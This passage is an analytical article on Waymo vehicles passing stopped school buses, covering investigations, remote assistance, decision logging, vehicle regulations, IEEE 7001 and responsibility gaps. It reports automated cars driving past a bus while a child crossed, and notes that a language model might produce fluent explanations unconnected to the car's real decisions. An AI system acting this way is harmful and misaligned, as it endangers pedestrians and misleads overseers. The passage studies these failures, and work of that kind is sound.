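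The January incident came after the update, so the old fault should not have caused it if the update worked. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update worked. In November 2026, the agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin violations, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo reports no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

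In both kinds of failure, a bystander sees a car stop for a bus and then pass it, but the remedies differ. For one, engineers have to change the order of the car's goals. For the other, they have to change the question put to the remote assistant, the assistant's training or how the car uses the answer.

### What a recorded state would have shown

A log of beliefs and intentions could help investigators distinguish the two. For the 2025 fault, it would show "obstructing a priority vehicle" becoming true just before the car set off. For the January incident, it might contain the entries below. The state names are invented, but the events come from the NTSB.

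| Event | Possible entry in the log | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops | Belief: school bus with active signals = possible. Intention: stay stopped | Why the software was unsure |
| The car asks | The question and the time | Whether it would have waited without an answer |
| The assistant answers | "No", the time and the assistant's identity | What the assistant saw, and which part of the question "No" denied |
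| The car drives on | Belief: school bus with active signals = no, source: remote assistant. Intention: continue | Whether it would have driven on anyway |

The first entry is less certain than it looks. Waymo explained in its reply to Markey that a car may ask for help even when it could confidently proceed, so a question doesn't prove that the car was uncertain. The log would need to record the car's belief separately, before the answer arrived.

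The last gap matters most for establishing the cause. Motional describes a simulation that could help close it, in which engineers replay a recorded event and observe how the software responds. Investigators could replay the Austin scene once with the answer "Yes" and once with no answer. If the car stayed put both times and left only after "No", then the "No" caused it to leave.

To explain the assistant's mistake, investigators also need to know what was on the screen. Aurora records each session from the moment the assistant opens the software. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, records its assistants' screens and adds their proposals to the vehicle's log. It does not keep the raw data streamed to the assistants once the session ends. A screen recording would show a blurred image, but not whether the camera or the connection caused the blur.

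A recorder may also miss the event. Motional's cars have a standard event data recorder, which stores collision data but nothing specific to automated driving. A second system collects automated-driving data around events such as collisions, minimum risk manoeuvres and disengagements. The Austin incident involved no collision, and a car that moves off normally may not trigger a minimum risk manoeuvre or a disengagement, so a system like this might not record it. Motional would still have the data because it uploads everything from each trip, but a company that kept only triggered recordings might not.

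### What the law requires

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's staff. The law comes closest to requiring an explanation in the recall procedure, where a manufacturer has to describe the defect. The public learned from Waymo's recall filing that the cars had "reasoned" that they "should proceed". But the filing describes a type of failure and does not have to explain any single event, and Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause empty.

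UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping and took effect in 2021, requires more detail. The car must record events such as the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre and a detected collision, each with a time and the software version. For some events it must also record a reason from a short list. For a takeover request, this could be a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver or a system failure. These codes are a very small set of explainable states, which show why the system handed back control but not why it braked or changed speed while driving.

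A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems also covers cars without a driver. The draft that UN experts approved in January 2026 requires manufacturers to give the authorities a structured safety argument, run a safety management system, and monitor and report on their cars in use. This gives regulators much more information about the system as a whole, but the draft does not require a reason for each manoeuvre.

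The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, include the car's requests to a remote operator and the operator's inputs among the events to record. In a case like the one in Austin, this record would show that the exchange took place and when, but an investigator would still need to know which of the car's beliefs the operator's answer changed.

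Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the main duties on companies. A company must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and a licensed operator must oversee journeys that have no responsible person on board. The government can require companies to collect and share data, and a company that withholds safety information or gives false information can commit an offence. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. They can demand evidence, which may include a log of the car's reasons if one exists, but the Act itself does not require the car to produce one. Regulations still being prepared will settle much of the detail, and the government aims to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

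Under the Act, a vehicle is not travelling autonomously if somebody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A vehicle can therefore count as autonomous with a remote assistant who answers occasional questions, but not with one who watches continuously, ready to brake, even though the second assistant might be more likely to catch a silent failure.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is, on paper, the strongest rule on human oversight, but it does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Article 2 exempts products under the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act's requirements, and the European Commission only has to take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to let their overseers understand what the system can and cannot do, spot faults, interpret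 its output correctly, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. A car that asked an ambiguous question without indicating what it would do with the answer would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

These rules mostly require data. None of them requires a car to record why it drove past a bus, so an investigator has to work out the reason from the data.

### IEEE 7001 and levels of transparency

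A technical standard, IEEE 7001, does ask for reasons. The engineering association IEEE published it in 2021 to make the transparency of autonomous systems measurable. It sets separate levels, from 0 to 5, for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. For users, they are roughly these:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
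| 1 | Documentation that explains how the system behaves |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | An answer, on request, about what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanation, adapted to the user and the situation |

The "why did you do that?" button for BDI agents is aimed at level 3, and CEMA's "what if" answers are close to level 4. Level 5 would not suit a safety driver, who has no time to follow a continuous commentary.

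At the higher levels of IEEE 7001 for investigators, the record includes the system's decisions and the reasons for them, as well as its inputs and outputs. The Austin investigation would need such a record. But the standard is voluntary unless a regulator or customer adopts it, and it measures whether an explanation is available. A language model that wrote fluent reasons unconnected to the car's path might satisfy the wording of level 3, so a regulator who adopted the standard should also test whether the explanations reflect how the car chose its path.

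### When an overseer can fairly be held responsible

When people hand control to a machine, it can become unclear who should answer for what it does. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and meaningful human control is one attempt to close it. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's account, which has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved, such as their expectation that it will obey traffic law. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or operates the system to both understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for it.

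Suryana and colleagues applied these conditions to interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Technical limits and bad weather weakened tracking, while uneven attention to safety instructions and drivers' varying confidence weakened tracing. The two conditions also apply to remote assistants, but the findings do not transfer directly, because these drivers sat behind the wheel with a duty to supervise and remote assistants have far less information.

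In January the Austin car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to the law's reason for stopping, that children may be crossing. In the 2025 fault, the car responded to a real human concern about blocking buses when a more important concern should have taken priority.

Tracing is harder. The assistant in Michigan gave a false answer, and would deserve some blame if the picture was clear and the answer careless. But the assistant had been asked about a fact, and may not have known that "No" would send the car past the bus. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a decision only if they could see what mattered, had time to consider it, and knew what the car would do with their reply. Waymo measures its assistants' accuracy and speed, and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake. Aiming for speed is reasonable when a car is blocking traffic, but not when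 it is waiting safely for a bus.

The people who decided that a single "No" could release the car had more time and more information than the assistant. Suryana and colleagues cite an argument by Banks and others that blaming drivers for failures that stem from the automation's design is ethically questionable. They also cite evidence that people blame drivers disproportionately, even when the system left them little chance to respond. The same could easily happen to remote assistants, because the log records who made a mistake and when, but may not record the design decision behind the question.

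A better message would make both the car's reasoning and the assistant's responsibility clearer. The car could send the live image with the message "Possible school bus, signals unclear. If you answer no, I will drive past", and include "cannot tell" as an option. The assistant would then be confirming both a belief and an intention, and could fairly be asked to account for the answer. Waymo would still have to account for letting the car act on that answer.
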